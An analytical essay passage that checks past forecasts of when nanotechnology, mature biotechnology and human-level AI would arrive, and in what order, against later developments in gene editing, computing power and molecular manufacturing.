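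Other researchers fold long strands of DNA into shapes. In 2022, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich made a rotary motor this way and drove it with an alternating electric field. Such machines are large and floppy compared with the rigid gears in Drexler's designs. DNA machines and AI-designed proteins may help researchers develop an assembler, but none of them can build a wide range of products to atomic precision.

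### How far biotechnology has come

Doctors can now treat patients by editing their genes. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that uses CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen sequence. Doctors remove stem cells from the patient's blood, edit them in a laboratory, destroy the remaining stem cells with chemotherapy, and put the edited ones back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not process ammonia because of a rare mutation. Researchers designed an editor for his mutation in about six months. After treatment he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though it was too early to call him cured.

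These two treatments succeeded partly because their targets were easy to reach. Doctors can take blood cells out of the body, and the fatty particles that carry the editor naturally collect in the liver. Most other organs are much harder to reach. Both diseases also come from a fault in a single gene, whereas most traits depend on many. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people linked about 12,000 places in the genome to height alone, and nobody could safely edit them all. Serious side effects also remain a risk. In October 2025, the company Intellia paused two late-stage trials after a patient developed severe liver damage. The patient later died.

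Biologists still don't fully understand even the simplest cells. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing nearly everything it could do without. They did not know what 149 of those genes did. They had written the genome themselves, but had to put it into an existing cell to get it working.

Control over ageing is much further off. Several drugs make mice live longer, but nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in people. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life.

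None of these forecasters put a date on mature biotechnology, so that step can be scored only on its order. Yudkowsky came closest in his plan, where he expected adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015. By 2030, he expected people whose brains had been modified in childhood to be contributing to the world. The first date passed without any such people, and the second forecast can no longer come true, because a child modified today would be only three or four in 2030. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, but he was trying to make them resistant to HIV.

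### The dates

Every nanotechnology date in the table that has passed was too early. Yudkowsky's was off by at least 16 years, Drexler's and the IEET column's by at least 11, and Joy's by at least six. Kurzweil's passed last year. The five errors are not independent, because some of the forecasters had relied on Drexler.

Yudkowsky's error was more serious than his single date suggests because he also gave a range. He put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, and then moved the midpoint to 2010. If he split the remaining 5% equally between earlier and later dates, he gave only a 2.5% chance that it would arrive after 2020. Such a narrow range was hard to justify for a machine that nobody had started to build.

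Drexler's 1993 prediction at Elon University is easier to check because it includes a quantity. He expected the devices of about 2015 to fit a million "modern supercomputers" in a pocket. In June 1993 the fastest supercomputer performed about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, so a million of them would perform 6 × 10¹⁶. A good phone in 2015 managed a few times 10¹¹, equal to several 1993 supercomputers, so his prediction was too high by a factor of more than 100,000.

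The forecasts for computing power did much better. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain as his lower estimate, and counted every synapse to get an upper one of 10¹⁷:

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67, or about 6 doublings

10¹⁷ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67,000, or about 16 doublings

Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and its Summit supercomputer passed the upper one in 2018. Moravec's 1998 forecast of cheap machines in the 2020s was also about right. A $1,600 graphics card released in 2022 performed nearly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

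Bostrom was less accurate about software. He correctly expected machines to learn instead of relying on facts that people typed in, and he thought Cyc was unlikely to convince sceptics. But he guessed neuroscientists would work out enough of the brain's learning rules by about 2012. He also thought backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections, without waiting for neuroscience.

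He was also less confident in his date for superhuman AI than it might seem. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to make the case for that date, and that he personally gave superhuman AI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

The forecasts for AI itself varied in accuracy. Lenat, Hall and Yudkowsky were all too optimistic. Yudkowsky's date assumed that no nanocomputers would be available, and none were, so it is fair to judge his forecast by that date. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, Yudkowsky will have been nine years too early and Hall ten. Vinge's range was wide and extends to 2030, so his forecast could still prove correct, and he was right that nothing of the kind would happen before 2005.

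The people who expected nanotechnology first went wrong by expecting it far too soon, not by putting AI too late. Yudkowsky put AI too early, and Kurzweil's date for it may turn out to be about right. This is a problem for the ordering argument, which is mostly about the brain and includes little about how hard assemblers might be to build.

### The order

Any judgment about the order is provisional, since none of the three technologies has fully arrived in the strong sense. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, who put nanotechnology before AI, were almost certainly wrong. They could still be right if somebody built an assembler before AI reached human level, but that would take an extraordinary breakthrough within a few years, from tools that still can't build a solid object.

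Hall put AI first and seems to have been right about the order, though he got the date wrong. Joy grouped the technologies without ranking them, and Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom didn't rank AI against nanotechnology, so their forecasts can't be judged on order. Lenat and the IEET column each gave a date for only one of the two.

Brown's forecast has held up well because he claimed less than the other forecasters. He expected the whole group of technologies to appear between 2010 and 2050, and warned that looking at one in isolation would mislead people. He predicted only one ordering, that simple nanotechnology would come before brain emulation, and this is still undecided. But his forecast was less useful than the others for choosing which technology to prepare for.

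Mature biotechnology was expected to arrive first or nearly first, but AI has overtaken it too. Although gene editing and AI have both advanced a lot since 2012, AI is much closer to human level than gene editing is to mature biotechnology.

### How definitions change the result

A determined defender of the old order can still make it come out right by choosing suitable definitions. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, wrote of the word's "strange dual meaning", and argued that nanotechnology's importance for the future depended on which one won out. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* dismissed the weaker meaning as largely a marketing gimmick. The same choice exists for biotechnology and AI:

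| Senses compared | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | AI | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak for all three | Human insulin from bacteria, 1982 | Doxil, a cancer drug in tiny fatty capsules, 1995 | XCON, a program that configured computer orders, 1980 | AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology |
| Weak for two, today's AI | Human insulin, 1982 | Doxil, 1995 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI |
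| Strong for all three | Control over ageing, not yet | Assembler, not yet | Human-level AI, nearly | AI well ahead |

The expected order appears only in the middle row, where engineered drugs and nanomaterials came before today's AI. That row compares modest versions of two technologies with a very advanced version of the third. When all three are modest, AI comes first by a couple of years. That result is also weak evidence, because it depends on which products one picks. A stricter judge might leave out XCON, which was a long list of hand-written rules, and someone else might date nanotechnology from much older materials.

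The strong senses are not equally demanding, though, which favours AI. Human-level AI only has to match something that already exists, whereas control over ageing would go beyond anything the human body does, and an assembler would go well beyond a ribosome. A fairer test for biotechnology might be to build a living cell entirely from non-living parts, which would only match nature. Nobody has done that either, so AI would still be ahead, but by less than the comparison with ageing suggests.

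### Why nanotechnology is late

Supporters of molecular manufacturing usually blame money and politics. In the Foresight Institute's account, Joy's warnings in 2000 made the chemist Richard Smalley fear for the government's nanotechnology funding. Smalley, a Nobel laureate and the programme's leading scientific spokesman, publicly set out his objections to assemblers in 2001. Foresight was on Drexler's side of this dispute, so its description of Smalley's motives may not be impartial. Smalley did have an interest in nanotechnology of the other kind, since MIT Technology Review reported that he directed a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice University. But he also knew a great deal about chemistry, and his objections could be correct even if he had a motive for raising them.

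Public opinion may have made things worse. Miller, in *What happened to nanotechnology*, recalls that after Europe's arguments over genetically modified food, people in the field worried that nanotechnology would face the next backlash. They especially did not want to discuss self-replicating machines. Miller also mentions a 2004 magazine article that portrayed Drexler as an outcast from the field he had made famous.

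The change in the meaning of "nanotechnology" helped determine which research got funded. Once the word included coatings, powders and ordinary chemistry, a government could fund nanotechnology generously without paying for any work on assemblers.

However, Hall pointed out that AI research had also drifted towards profitable applications, so that drift can't fully explain why AI succeeded and nanotechnology did not. The difference seems to be that AI's side projects helped researchers build more general systems. Work on recognising photographs and translating text produced methods that later went into general-purpose models, and each improvement brought in money for the next. Making a better sunscreen doesn't help researchers build an assembler. People will also pay for a partly reliable translator, whereas a partly working assembler has few customers.

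Lack of money is also hard to separate from technical difficulty, because investors avoid projects that look too difficult. Two attempts give some idea of what more money might have achieved. In 2008, a British research council gave Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham about $3 million to test a proposal by Freitas and Merkle for building diamond with the tip of a microscope. The group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pushing them, but it didn't build diamond. Zyvex's private founder wanted an assembler and didn't depend on the government's definition of the field, but the company ended up selling a tool for patterning silicon. Both efforts were small by the standards of AI, so they are weak evidence that the problem is hard and don't show that a much larger programme would have failed.

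The required accuracy gives a better idea of the difficulty. If a machine places N atoms and gets each one wrong with probability ε, the chance of a perfect product is:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ e^(−εN)

One of Bradbury's smaller parts has about 300,000 atoms. To have an even chance of making it perfectly, an assembler could make only about one error in 430,000 placements. The chemistry laboratories use to make DNA has roughly one error in 200 steps, so they rarely make single strands much longer than 200 letters in a single run. An assembler would have to be about 2,000 times as accurate. Designers could relax this requirement by checking each step or by choosing parts that still work with a few atoms out of place, but checking would slow the assembler down and require instruments that can find the errors.

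In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing could become. It recommended experiments to find out. Few were done, so the technical question is still partly open. The delay most likely happened because assemblers were much harder to build than Drexler's supporters believed, and the lack of saleable products along the way then discouraged funding. The redefinition of the field probably made this worse, but it would have mattered much less if a crude assembler had worked in 1995.

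### What one sequence can prove

AI reached its present level without nanocomputers, disassemblers or broad control over living cells, so it did not need them to get this far. That will remain true whether or not assemblers are ever built.

The ordering argument also had a weaker form, in which AI would *probably* come last, and a single sequence is much weaker evidence against that form. Suppose AI had a 20% chance of coming first if the argument was sound and a 60% chance if it was unsound. Seeing AI come first is then three times as likely if the argument is unsound. Someone who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should now give it 25%, which is a big change but well short of a refutation.

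We also can't tell from the sequence how easily things might have gone differently. Much depended on facts unrelated to brains or molecules, such as the popularity of video games, which paid for the development of graphics processors. With a different market for chips and a large government programme for assemblers, the gap might have been much smaller. Testing whether engineers generally build simpler things first would require many pairs of technologies, with estimates of their complexity made before anyone knew which came first.
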